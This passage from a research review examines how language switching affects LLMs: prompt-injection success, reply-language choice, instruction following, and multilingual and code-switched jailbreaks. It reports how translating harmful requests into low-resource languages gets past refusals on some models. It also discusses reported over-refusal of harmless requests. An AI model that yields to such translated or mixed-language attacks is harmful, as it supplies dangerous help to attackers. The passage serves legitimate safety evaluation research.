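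One of the study's checks suggests that language is only part of the explanation. When the researchers translated the foreign prompts back into English before the agent saw them, the success rate fell from 47.3 to 40.4 percent, still 7.7 points above the rate for the original English. Hofman and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to "deeper agent-level reasoning limits across languages", but the agent was reading English here. A more likely cause is that two rounds of translation changed the wording, perhaps making the user's task less clear and the attack relatively more prominent. If so, about half of the original 14.6-point gap comes from translation rather than the language the agent reads.

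There is very little evidence on code-switched requests. *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish* (2026) includes prompts in Tanglish, an everyday mixture of Tamil and English. Attacks succeeded in 5 of 16 cases with English prompts, 1 of 16 with Tamil and 5 of 15 with Tanglish. According to the study, these numbers are too small for comparing languages.

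### What an attacker gains by switching

The effect probably depends on the model. When researchers translated only the command, English usually worked best, but Qwen3-32B obeyed Russian more often. When they kept the command in English and changed the document's language, most models behaved about the same. The rise in *MAPS* came from changing the language of the user's side of the prompt, so it is not evidence that an attacker should write in a foreign language.

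The same model can respond differently to a language switch in different software. *NameTrap* (2026) tested six coding agents running the same Qwen model. The planted text consisted of misleading variable names, which nudged the agents towards insecure code without giving them a command. When the user's request was in Traditional Chinese instead of English, the attack's success rate fell from 56 to 37 percent for Aider and from 22.5 to 20 percent for OpenHands, but it rose for some of the other agents.

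Models also differ widely in how often they follow planted commands, even apart from language. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to plant commands. Success rates ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 percent across the 13 models, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its general ability.

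For security, though, the worst case matters more than the average over languages, because an attacker can try several languages and keep whichever works. The attacker would stay with English against GPT-OSS and switch to Russian against Qwen. None of these studies searched for the best wording separately in each language, so they may underestimate what a determined attacker could do. *INFUSE* (October 2026), a newer benchmark for planted commands, doesn't fill this gap, because its 56 handwritten attacks are all in English.

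## Which language does a model follow when a prompt contains several?

Most people who mix languages in a prompt do so innocently, to ask a question in one language about a text in another. The model has to choose a language for its reply, usually without being told which to use. Oh and colleagues examined 335 Korean-English conversations, and users stated which language they wanted in only 45, many of which were translation requests.

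Suppose a student pastes in an English paragraph and asks in Korean for a summary. The summary should be in Korean, because the student wants to understand the paragraph. If the student instead pastes in a paragraph from their own English essay and asks in Korean for the grammar to be fixed, the reply should be in English, because the corrected paragraph has to go back into the essay.

Both prompts have a Korean instruction and English content, so no rule based only on the languages can get both right. The model has to work out what the student will do with the answer. *OLA*, the benchmark that Oh and colleagues built, divides such tasks into two kinds. The reply should be in the instruction language when the user wants to understand a text, as with summaries, explanations and questions, and in the content language when the user wants to change or continue the text. For a single sentence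 that mixes languages, the reply should be in the matrix language.

Native speakers of Korean and English checked these expectations, and the researchers kept only the prompts on which these annotators agreed. For over 90 percent of the prompts, the annotators said that if a reply came in the wrong language, they would specify the language next time or reject the reply.

### The right answer in the wrong language

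*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "language confusion" for a model's failure to write in the language the user wants. The error can affect a whole response, a line or a single word.

Their test covered 15 languages, and its results are now mainly of historical interest. When users wrote in one language and expected a reply in the same one, Llama 3 70B kept every line in the right language in only 46 percent of responses, while Llama 3.1 did so in 99 percent. Models did worse when an English prompt asked for a reply in another language. Llama 3.1 fell to 81 percent, and GPT-4o fell from 99 to 92 percent. *Language Confusion Gate*, a later study, describes unintended mixing as infrequent and finds that even when a model picks a word in the wrong language, a word in the correct one is usually among its top predictions.

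A reply in the wrong language can still be a correct answer, but many tests don't distinguish it from an incorrect one. *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026) examines how models respond to prompts that contain distracting text in another language. Hindi distractors made Llama 3.1 8B switch script in 148 responses to questions that it had answered correctly without them. The scoring program compared each response with a reference answer, so it marked all 148 as wrong, but 120 were correct answers in the wrong script. Allowing for them cut the model's apparent error rate from 71 to 47 percent. Three other models instead declined to answer more often when prompts contained distractors.

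Changing the language of the instructions can make a model more accurate but less likely to answer in the language of the question. Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (*LINGUAMAP*, 2026) gave Qwen-3-32B multiple-choice exam questions in six languages. When the whole prompt was in the question's language, the model answered 52 percent correctly and used that language 45 percent of the time. When the instructions were in English, accuracy rose to 61 percent, but the model used the question's language only 8 percent of the time.

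It is debatable how many of those replies were mistakes. Someone who writes instructions in English and pastes in a French exam question may well want the answer in English, unless they ask for French. English would be correct under the *OLA* rule for questions about a text.

### What models do with mixed prompts

Oh and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1, Qwen 2.5, EXAONE 4 and OLMo 3.1. They counted a reply as correct if its main language was the expected one, even if it included a few borrowed words. The models chose the correct language for 61 to 86 percent of the mixed sentences and 58 to 68 percent of the prompts whose instruction and content were in different languages. *Evaluating LLMs' Language Confusion in Code-switching Context*, an earlier paper from the same group by Oh, Yoo and Oh, also found leading models inconsistent on both kinds of prompt.

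These scores are worse than they look. About half the prompts in each set required a Korean reply, so a program that always wrote Korean would score around 50 percent.

Some of the models came close to doing that. When a Korean sentence contained English nouns, they replied in Korean more than 99 percent of the time. When an English sentence contained Korean nouns, GPT-5.1 replied in English only 24 percent of the time and Gemini 3 Pro only 22 percent. All five models were nearly always correct when the prompt named the language to use, so the errors came from choosing the wrong language rather than from an inability to write English.

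The bias also appears with languages other than Korean. GPT-5.1 replied in English to only 9 percent of English sentences containing Chinese nouns and 17 percent of those containing Indonesian nouns. Indonesian uses the same alphabet as English, so an unfamiliar script can't be the whole cause. For these two languages, however, the researchers did not ask native speakers which reply they would expect.

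Models seem to rely on shallow clues to choose a reply language. For English sentences with Korean nouns, a Korean reply was more likely when the share of Korean characters was higher or when the last word was Korean. The language of the first word made no difference. The question about warm-up sets quoted earlier ends in the Korean word for "exercise", which makes a Korean reply more likely even though the question's grammar is English.

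Word order might therefore explain part of the bias, but something else must also favour the non-English language. A Korean sentence ends in its verb, which stays Korean when someone swaps in English nouns, while an English sentence often ends in a noun. But Indonesian puts objects after the verb, as English does, and GPT-5.1 still replied in Indonesian to 97 percent of the Indonesian sentences with English nouns.

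Post-training may be partly responsible. Versions of Qwen and OLMo tuned towards preferred responses leaned further towards Korean than versions that were only pre-trained. Oh and colleagues suggest that mixed-language prompts in the training data may mostly be paired with non-English replies. Another kind of training, which rewards answers that a program can check, partly reversed the shift.

Post-training also introduced stray characters from languages that were not in the prompt. When the prompts were Korean sentences with English nouns, such characters appeared in 0.2 percent of the base OLMo model's replies and 10 percent of the fully trained version's. In one reply about Korea's liberation from Japan, a tuned OLMo model wrote most of the word for "colonialism" in Cyrillic.

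### The same question from different people

*OLA* assumes that the prompt alone determines the right language. In *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that the right language also depends on who is asking. A Korean speaker with limited English who asks a mostly English question may still want the explanation in Korean.

Researchers gave models invented conversations that revealed how well a user knew each language, followed by a mixed-language question. The models mostly ignored the conversation history and chose the language of their reply based on the grammar of the latest question. When the question was in English with some Korean words, EXAONE 3.5 usually replied in the same mix, so it gave native Korean speakers with limited English a suitable reply only 19 percent of the time.

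This seems to contradict the Korean bias in *OLA*, since here a model stuck to English grammar, but several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. In their main tests, Jang and colleagues used two small models, EXAONE 3.5 and Qwen 3.5, and placed a whole conversation before the question. They also identified a reply's language from its grammar, whereas *OLA* used a general language detector, which could label an English sentence full of Korean words as Korean. Detection can't explain the whole difference, though, because many of the wrong replies in *OLA* were in Korean from the start.

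The standard that Jang and colleagues applied is also less reliable than *OLA*'s. They paired every question with every type of user, so some questions in Korean grammar were attributed to people with limited Korean. When 25 Korean-English bilinguals chose suitable replies for the same users and questions, only 71 percent of their choices matched the standard. Agreement was higher, at 81 percent, for users with limited skill in their second language, who are probably the users for whom the choice matters most.

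### Can a prompt or more training fix the choice?

The simplest fix is to name the language for the reply. A developer whose app serves thousands of people can't do that in advance, but might instead give the model a rule for choosing. Oh and colleagues tested the matrix-language rule, first alone and then with four examples. The table shows how often each model correctly replied in English to English sentences with Korean nouns.

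| Model | No guidance | Rule | Rule and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 97% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24% | 41% | 17% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 57% | 34% | 38% |
| EXAONE 4 | 52% | 46% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 75% | 26% | 3% |

The rule solved the problem for Gemini but made it much worse for Qwen, so a developer who tested it on only one of these models would draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

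Asking models to decide on a language before answering did not reliably help either, and most did worse on mixed sentences. On average, the reply matched the language named in the reasoning more than 92 percent of the time, so the errors came mainly from choosing the wrong language.

Oh and colleagues then trained OLMo to prefer replies in the matrix language, using 1,079 pairs of replies to mixed sentences in which only one reply was in that language. Its success rate rose from 57 to 66 percent on English sentences with Korean nouns, and from 32 to 49 percent on English sentences with Chinese nouns, which the training did not include. The paper's text gives slightly different figures for both, with gains of similar size.

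The training also raised success from 78 to 84 percent when the instruction was Korean and the content English, but success fell from 48 to 44 percent when the instruction was English and the content Korean. Oh and colleagues conclude that the failures come from insufficient training rather than a basic limit of the models. The near-perfect results when the prompt named a language support this conclusion better than the training results do, because the trained model still got a third of the English sentences wrong.

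Jang and colleagues got larger gains with more training data. They first trained their models on example replies and then rewarded them for choosing a suitable language. For users who were not in the training data, EXAONE's rate of suitable replies rose from 64 to 85 percent and Qwen's from 65 to 87 percent. GPT-5.6 Terra, a much stronger model, reached only 78 percent when its prompt contained both the user's profile and a rule for choosing the language. But the models were trained to follow the researchers' own standard, and the bilinguals' choices differed from that standard almost a third of the time.

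Other repairs deal with stray words or a drift into the wrong language. *Language Confusion Gate* filters out tokens from unsuitable languages as the model writes, and *TLPO* (2026) retrains a model at the tokens where it tends to go wrong. Tamo and colleagues raised Qwen-3-32B's use of the intended language above 98 percent by retraining only its last layers. These methods can keep a model in Korean when Korean is the right choice, but none was designed to distinguish a request for a summary from a request to fix grammar.

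### When the user switches in mid-conversation

*Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring* (Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova, 2026) tested what happens when a user switches languages partway through a conversation. It used 182 conversations of 3 to 19 turns. Each ended with a question that required the model to recall something the user had said or to keep following an earlier instruction, such as a limit of four words per item. The researchers translated the English conversations into German, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic, then changed the language of the last question only.

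The table shows how often five models replied in the language of that last question, and how often they did the task correctly. All figures are averages over the four languages.

| Model | Followed switch from English | Followed switch to English | Correct, no switch (not English) | Correct, switch from English | Correct, switch to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.6% | 95.1% | 58.7% | 59.2% | 52.5% |
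| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.3% | 73.8% | 70.1% | 70.9% | 70.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.3% | 51.9% | 40.3% | 42.9% | 37.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.1% | 7.7% | 48.5% | 48.9% | 49.9% |
| Command R+ | 89.3% | 0.8% | 11.3% | 15.0% | 11.4% |

When a user switched from English to another language, all five models nearly always switched too. When the user switched back to English, GPT-5 almost always followed, but Claude and Command R+ almost never did. Gemini followed 82 percent of the time in short conversations and 61 percent in long ones.

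Task accuracy changed much less. Claude did the task as well when it replied in the "wrong" language as when there was no language switch, so it evidently understood the English question. The researchers call accuracy "stable", which is a little generous to GPT-5, since it lost about six points after a switch to English. DeepSeek scored 50 percent when everything was in English and well below that in every other condition, but most of that drop also appeared without a switch.

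Kim and colleagues describe Claude and Command R+ as "context-anchoring", meaning that they stay in the language of the conversation so far. That description doesn't fit the first column of the table, where Claude followed a user's switch from English to Spanish 96 percent of the time instead of continuing in English. Its behavior looks more like a bias toward whichever language wasn't English.

Further tests on Claude with other language pairs suggest that the order of the languages hardly mattered. When the conversation switched from Chinese to German, Claude replied in German 64 percent of the time. When it switched from German to Chinese, Claude replied in Chinese 35 percent of the time, which leaves about 65 percent for German if the remaining replies stayed in the earlier language. The same calculation for Spanish and Arabic gives about 81 percent Arabic in both directions. Claude's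 replies seem to have followed a ranking of languages with English at the bottom, which fits the non-English bias in *OLA* better than a tendency to stay in the earlier language.

An explicit instruction to reply in the language of the user's latest message had almost no effect. Claude's rate of return to English fell from 7.7 to 7.1 percent. This is surprising because the models in *OLA* nearly always complied when a prompt named a language. Perhaps "reply in English" is easier for models to follow than a rule that requires them to detect a switch. But the test used only one wording of the rule, and Gemini's large improvement in *OLA* shows that such rules can work.

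Some users would prefer a model that stays in the earlier language, for example if they had switched to English by accident. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the difference as a policy choice. That choice is clearly a failure when the developer has asked for something else.

### Do models follow English instructions more closely?

English seems to have a weak influence on which language a model replies in, but it could still be the best language for instructions. Earlier studies generally found that it was, even for tasks in other languages. However, many of them translated their instructions from English, so poor translation could explain why non-English instructions did worse.

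Enomoto, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Fair Comparison without Translationese*, removed this problem. They wrote down what each instruction had to contain, had GPT-4 write it separately in each language, and asked native speakers to polish the wording. The texts the models had to work on were also originals, not translations. They tested three small open models in up to seven languages, including German, Japanese and Indonesian.

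The models followed the English instructions more closely. In a reading test, they had to copy an answer from a passage without adding anything. Llama 3 broke this rule in 46 percent of cases when the instruction was in English and 61 percent when it was in the language of the passage. For Qwen2 the figures were 37 and 58 percent, and for Mistral NeMo 27 and 47 percent. In a second task, the models had to give a simpler synonym and avoid long replies, and the difference between instruction languages was at most four points.

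Following instructions more closely did not always produce better answers. English instructions led to more correct answers in the reading test, but instructions in the text's own language led to better synonyms. English instructions also led to more replies in the wrong language. In the synonym task, Llama 3 replied in the wrong language 10 percent of the time with English instructions and 7 percent of the time with instructions in the text's language.

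The instruction language probably affects larger models less. *IFMTBench* (2026) gives models the same translation tasks with instructions in seven languages. Instruction-following scores varied by 27 percent between the best and worst instruction language for Qwen3.5 0.8B, a very small model, and by 3 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the instructions contained several requirements, the gap doubled for Qwen and shrank to about 1 percent for Gemini.

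The most complete comparison, *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), independently varies the languages of the request, the source text and the reply. It gives the example of an employee who writes a request in Spanish, attaches an English email thread and needs a summary for colleagues in China. The researchers built short tasks for all 27 combinations of English, Spanish and Chinese, and told 20 models which language to reply in. A reply succeeded only if its meaning, language and format were all correct.

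| Success rate when this is in... | English | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction | 74.4% | 75.5% | 73.7% |
| The content | 72.9% | 75.8% | 75.0% |
| The reply | 81.9% | 71.1% | 70.6% |

The language of the reply mattered far more than the language of the instruction, which made almost no difference. English instructions weren't the best, and they produced the fewest replies in the correct language, 88 percent compared with 93 percent for Chinese instructions. Enomoto and colleagues had also found this drawback.

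Strict marking explains part of the gap between reply languages. For example, a Spanish reply failed if it kept the English word "Room" before a room number. In a subset of the tasks that tested whether replies stayed in one language, a more lenient rule raised the success rate for Spanish from 55 to 64 percent. The rate for Chinese barely changed, and English stayed far ahead of both at 90 percent.

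All three languages have plenty of training data, so the result may not extend to Nepali or Swahili. Broader benchmarks include *Marco-Bench-MIF* (2025), which covers 30 languages, and *IndicIFEval* (2026), which covers 14 Indian languages. But they adapt whole tasks into each language, so a low score could come from trouble understanding the instruction or trouble writing the reply. Results from Zhan and colleagues suggest that writing the reply is often harder.

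The small effect of instruction language also makes some results on planted commands harder to explain. English commands misled GPT-OSS-20B far more often than Russian ones did. If ordinary instructions work about equally well in several major languages, the model following English better probably isn't the only reason for such a wide gap. The comparison is loose because Zhan and colleagues tested neither that model nor Russian.

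## Do translated or mixed-language requests get past refusals more often?

In 2023, someone who wanted harmful help from ChatGPT could sometimes get it just by asking in another language. For *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had native speakers translate 315 harmful English requests into nine languages. The researchers sent each version to ChatGPT and GPT-4 without any other jailbreak technique and measured how often the answer was unsafe. The table groups the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages that most developers train on.

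| Language of the request | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| High-resource (Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese) | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Medium-resource (Arabic, Korean, Thai) | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Low-resource (Bengali, Swahili, Javanese) | 14.9% | 10.2% |

Deng and colleagues concluded that speakers of low-resource languages were about three times as likely to run into harmful content as speakers of high-resource ones. For ChatGPT, this result depends heavily on Bengali. The model answered 28 percent of the Bengali requests unsafely, but an average of about 8 percent of those in Swahili and Javanese, which is lower than the figure for medium-resource languages. The amount of training text was therefore only a rough guide to the risk. It is also a poor guide to how many people are affected, since Bengali, though low-resource, has about 285 million native speakers.

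An attacker who tried each request in all nine languages would have succeeded in at least one for 45 percent of the requests on ChatGPT and 27 percent on GPT-4. But nine attempts are usually more likely to succeed than one, and the study did not compare these rates with those for nine rewordings in English.

The researchers also combined each request with a popular English jailbreak text, so non-English requests became mixed-language prompts. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 72 percent of English requests and an average of 81 percent of non-English ones. For GPT-4, the figures were 28 and 41 percent. Switching languages raised the unsafe rate, but most of the effect came from the jailbreak text.

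### The gap in newer models

Both of those models are long out of date. More recently, government AI institutes in Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models that anyone can download, in ten languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, including in Mandarin and Japanese. In every language, the share of acceptable responses stayed within about 10 to 15 percent of the English result.

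The models did worst in the category the institutes call jailbreaking. However, its prompts came from a set of prompt injection tests, and the testers put the system's instructions and the attack into a single message. Some of those failures may therefore be successful prompt injections rather than failures to refuse.

The leading commercial models seem to have closed most of the gap between major languages. Claude Mythos Preview responded harmlessly to 97.8 percent of harmful requests, with minimal differences between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, according to its *System Card* (2026), the safety report Anthropic published with the model in April.

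For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic pools the results for the same seven languages. The model responded harmlessly to 94.7 percent of harmful requests on its own and to 99.5 percent with the standing instructions it gets in the claude.ai app. Pooling can hide a weak language. If every harmful response had come in a single language, and each language had the same number of requests, the failure rate in that language would be about 3.5 percent with the app's instructions and about 37 percent without them.

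None of the seven languages above has as little training text as Yoruba or Igbo. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models in English and six African languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili and Yoruba. It also tested most of the models in isiXhosa. GPT-4.1 labelled each answer "jailbroken" if it gave the harmful help, "refused" if it clearly declined, and "deflected" if it did neither, usually because the model seemed not to understand.

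On average, the judge found harmful answers to about the same share of requests in English (16 percent) and in African languages (17 percent). Refusals fell from 78 percent in English to about 63 percent in the African languages, mostly because deflections rose from 6 to 20 percent. Akinode and colleagues conclude that poor comprehension is the main problem.

That average combines two kinds of requests with very different attack success rates. Some are direct translations of JailbreakBench, a widely used public set of harmful English requests. Others are new requests about African situations, which people in Nigeria wrote in English and translators then adapted. The table gives the rates for each, with the African figures averaged over the six languages.

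| Model | JailbreakBench, English | JailbreakBench, African languages | New requests, English | New requests, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1% | 3% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 4% | 20% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1% | 7% | 19% | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 32% | 23% | 29% |
| Grok-4.3 | 10% | 9% | 24% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 0% | 18% | 22% | 19% |

Translated JailbreakBench requests clearly got past refusals more often than the English versions for most of these models, and far more often for Haiku and DeepSeek. Haiku gave harmful answers to 58 percent of the Yoruba versions. But with the new requests, four of the six models gave harmful answers more often in English.

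How the researchers chose the new requests probably explains part of this. They removed drafts that GPT-5.2 easily refused in English, so English refusals were already unreliable on the remaining requests. But the filter can't explain everything, because a third set of requests was never filtered. For that set, native speakers rewrote the JailbreakBench requests with African names and institutions, which raised the success rate in English from 0 to 12 percent for DeepSeek and from 2 to 11 percent for Opus 4.8.

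Akinode and colleagues take this as evidence that local detail makes models more vulnerable. Local detail may also make some requests less harmful. In one of their examples, a request for a guide to cheating in online exams became a question about how schools in Uganda cheat in national exams, which a journalist might reasonably ask. Developers may also have trained their models on JailbreakBench, or on similar requests, in English. The English rates would then be unusually low for those requests, and translating them would show how the models treat less familiar ones.

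The gap can also widen when an attacker keeps altering a request until the model complies. When the researchers automated this attack on the JailbreakBench requests, GPT-5.2's rate of harmful answers rose from 1 to 5 percent in English and from 3 to about 24 percent in the African languages. Some of that difference could be an artefact, because the search stops as soon as the judge labels an answer harmful. Each attempt is another chance for the judge to mislabel a harmless answer, so if it makes more of these mistakes in Yoruba than in English, the attack would inflate the Yoruba rate more.

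### Ten languages in one sentence

An attacker can also mix languages within a request instead of translating all of it. Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024) ran the first large test of this in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They took the 315 requests from Deng and colleagues, in English and the nine translations, and had GPT-4o blend the versions of each request into one. Each blended request contained about eight languages, with English making up a fifth of the tokens.

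The study covers ten models, all from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was harmful and whether the model had understood the request. The table shows averages for the six models with full published figures.

| Form of the request | Harmful answers | Understood |
|---|---|---|
| English | 14% | 93% |
| Chinese | 17% | 93% |
| Korean | 22% | 87% |
| Javanese | 26% | 63% |
| Mixed | 30% | 74% |

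Yoo and colleagues' headline result is that mixing languages produced 46.7 percent more successful attacks than English. That figure doesn't match their results for the six models, where the average success rate more than doubled. The attack succeeded 46.74 percent of the time against one model, Qwen 1.5 7B, so they may have mistakenly reported that rate as the overall increase.

Whatever the right figure is, translation alone produced most of the increase. Putting the whole request into Javanese raised the average by 12 points, and mixing ten languages raised it by another 4. Mixing worked less well than translation against Claude 3 Sonnet, which gave harmful answers to 3 percent of the mixed requests, 9 percent of the Javanese ones and 13 percent of the Korean ones. Yoo and colleagues suspect that Anthropic had trained Claude on many of these requests, which came from the company's own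 public dataset. If so, the English words in a mixed request may have helped the model recognise it.

The comprehension scores further weaken the case that mixing languages gets past refusals more often than Javanese alone. If a model must understand a request to give a harmful answer, the six models gave harmful answers to about 15 percent of the requests they understood in English and 41 percent in both Javanese and the mixture. On that assumption, the mixture drew more harmful answers than Javanese on average only because the models understood more of it. Individual models varied. The rate was higher in the mixture than in Javanese for GPT-3.5 (45 versus 28 percent) but lower for Llama 3 8B (43 versus 52 percent).

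This calculation is rough because the comprehension score may count some evasive answers as misunderstandings. A model fails if it only remarks on the mixture of languages or asks what the user means, but it could do either to avoid a harmful request it understood. By this score, GPT-4o understood 83 percent of harmless mixed questions but only 67 percent of harmful mixed requests. Yoo and colleagues think that harmful content interferes with comprehension. Evasive answers would produce the same pattern, and the harmless questions also used a different set of languages, which included German and Japanese, for example, instead of Javanese and Thai.

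Some answers were confused. GPT-3.5 responded to one mixed-language request by translating a phrase from it into several languages, which is no use to an attacker. A tester who counted every non-refusal as a successful attack would include that answer. The share of answers containing a refusal phrase fell 43 points, from 97 percent in English to 54 percent in the mixture, while the share of harmful answers rose only 16 points.

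Clearer wording weakened the attack. When the researchers built the mixtures from machine translations instead of the native speakers' versions, the models understood 85 percent of the requests, up from 74, but gave harmful answers to 26 percent, down from 30. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the native speakers had used slang and indirect expressions, whereas the machine translations were formal and direct. Better comprehension of a harmful request may therefore not lead to more harmful answers, because a model also has to understand a request to recognize that it should refuse.

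Two further experiments varied how many languages were mixed and which ones. The researchers tried every combination of two, four, six, eight and ten languages on GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, nearly 161,000 requests in all. Harmful answers became more common as the number of languages grew. Among six-language mixtures, they were more common when more of the languages were low-resource.

Mixing even two languages got past refusals more often than using one. Yoo and colleagues infer that bilingual users could easily get harmful answers by writing as they normally do, but the experiment gives little support for that. Only 9 of the 45 possible pairs include English, so most of the two-language requests combined pairs such as Thai and Bengali or Korean and Swahili. GPT-4o also wrote the mixed requests, and nobody checked whether a bilingual person would switch languages at the same points.

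### Mixing as bilingual speakers do

*TukaBench* tests a more natural mixture. Akinode and colleagues had a model mix each of their 343 new requests with English, guided by examples from native speakers. A bilingual annotator for each language then rewrote any sentence that sounded unnatural. The table shows attack success rates averaged over six languages. It leaves out isiXhosa because the researchers ran out of time to check its mixed sentences.

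| Model | English | African language | African language mixed with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 13% | 10% |
| Grok-4.3 | 24% | 17% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 29% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20% | 12% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 22% | 19% | 19% |

On these figures, mixing languages gives an attacker no advantage. The success rate of mixed requests was about the same as, or lower than, that of requests entirely in the African language, and it was never much above the English rate. These are averages, though, and some individual rates rose. DeepSeek's rose by about 5 points in Hausa and Yoruba and fell by 6 in Amharic. With 343 requests in each language, a change of two or three points could easily be chance.

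The number of refusals changed more. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 71 percent of the requests in English, 42 percent in the African languages and 65 percent in the mixture. GPT-4o refused 68, 52 and 63 percent. For both models, adding some English brought back most of the refusals that translation had removed. The likely explanation is that the English words made the requests easier to understand, since Haiku's deflections fell from 29 to 14 percent. Better understanding did not lead to more harmful answers, and Haiku gave fewer.

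Opus 4.8 refused about 70 percent of these requests in both English and the African languages, and 75 percent in the mixture.

The two studies of mixing seem to disagree, but they started with different kinds of requests. Yoo and colleagues mixed words from nine other languages, some of them low-resource, into English requests that models understood easily. Akinode and colleagues took requests that models often misunderstood and added words from English, the language they know best. In both studies, the models refused more when they could read more of the request. The age of the models may matter too, since those in the first study were all from 2024 or earlier, and most were small. But age can't explain the whole difference, because both studies tested GPT-4o. In the first, the ten-language mixture raised its rate of harmful answers from 14 percent in English to 26 percent. In the second,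 the rate was 24 percent both in English and in English mixed with an African language. The first study predates models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the ten-language mixture could still work on some of the newer ones.

The evidence that mixing languages works as an attack in its own right is therefore weak. It comes from tests of old models with artificial sentences, and even in those tests, mixing added little to the effect of using a low-resource language alone. The evidence for translation is stronger. Translated requests still get past refusals on some recent models, such as Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-3.2, when the language is low-resource and the model reliably refuses the same request in English.

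### Translation errors and unreliable judges

All these comparisons are valid only if the request means the same thing in each language and the judge is equally accurate in each, and either condition may not hold.

A poor translation can distort the result in either direction. It may turn a harmful request into a harmless one, so that a helpful answer is wrongly counted as a failure, or it may garble the request so badly that the model cannot answer. Even a faithful translation may keep details that look odd in the new language. Vij and colleagues note that leaving English names in a translated request makes it a mixed-language prompt, and they think this makes the safety test less effective. The direct translations in *TukaBench* also kept their Western names and settings, so those prompts may not have been purely African-language either. Vij and colleagues recommend rewriting requests for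 each culture, but then the requests are no longer the same, as the Ugandan exam question shows.

The choice of judge, which decides whether an answer is unsafe, can affect the results as much as translation does. Deng and colleagues found that ChatGPT answered 0.6 percent of their English requests unsafely, and 2.2 percent of the Chinese ones. Yoo and colleagues used the same 315 requests on a later version of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, and reported 15.4 percent for English and 13.5 percent for Chinese. The rate was therefore higher in Chinese than in English in the first study, but slightly lower in the second.

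The change of model version and the scoring may both be partly responsible. Yoo and colleagues allowed an answer to count as both a refusal and a successful attack. GPT-3.5 used a refusal phrase in 99 percent of its English answers, so at least 14 percent of all its English answers must have counted as both. A stricter definition of success could remove most of the successful attacks counted in English, which would make the gap between languages look much larger in proportion.

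Vij and colleagues found that models answering in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Swahili sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. A judge model that checked only for an apology would miss this. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, models tended to avoid a direct "no", which would be impolite, so a judge model might misclassify a real refusal as evasion. The institutes had human annotators overrule the judge model wherever their labels differed, and concluded that human oversight is still necessary.

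In 2023, Deng and colleagues found that their judge agreed closely with people, with a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. But both rated English machine translations of the answers. If Google Translate had made a harmful Javanese answer sound innocent, both would probably have missed it.

For *TukaBench*, three native speakers of each language labeled the original answers of five models to 50 requests. GPT-4.1, used as a judge, agreed with the majority of the three in 80 percent of cases in Swahili, 61 percent in Yoruba and 57 percent in Amharic. The newer judges Gemini 3.5 and Claude Opus 5 did only slightly better overall, at 70 and 68 percent compared with GPT-4.1's 65 percent. The task is also hard for people. In Amharic, the three annotators each chose a different label for 14 percent of the answers.

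These ratings raise a serious doubt about the main result. The table compares them with the judge's ratings of the same five models on the full set of requests.

| Ratings of the five models | Harmful | Refused | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, English | 18% | 77% | 5% |
| Judge, African languages | 18% | 66% | 16% |
| Native speakers, African languages | 33% | 35% | 32% |

Translation did not change how often these models gave harmful answers, according to the judge's ratings, but native speakers rated the answers to a third of the African-language requests as harmful. For GPT-5.2, the judge's figure was 9 percent and the native speakers' was 26 percent.

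Akinode and colleagues describe the 50 requests as representative. If they are, the judge missed almost half of the harmful answers, and translation may work much better than the study found. But nobody rated the English answers by hand, and people might have found more harm in those too. The comparison between mixed and unmixed requests has a similar weakness, because English words make an exchange easier to read for both the judge and the tested model.

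Even some of the English labels are hard to believe. *TukaBench* reports that GPT-5.2 refused 72 percent of its harmless English requests on sensitive subjects and that Claude Opus 4.8 refused 46 percent. In Anthropic's own tests without a system prompt, recent Claude models refused fewer than 1 percent of such requests. The two sets of requests differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. The only judge instructions printed in the *TukaBench* paper assume the request is harmful, so the judge may have mislabeled responses to the harmless ones.

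### When misunderstanding looks like safety

A low rate of harmful answers can be misleading even when the judge is right. The five models gave harmful answers less often in Igbo than in Swahili (22 percent of requests versus 29 percent, by native speakers' ratings), even though they also refused much less often in Igbo (27 percent versus 62 percent). Half of the Igbo responses were deflections.

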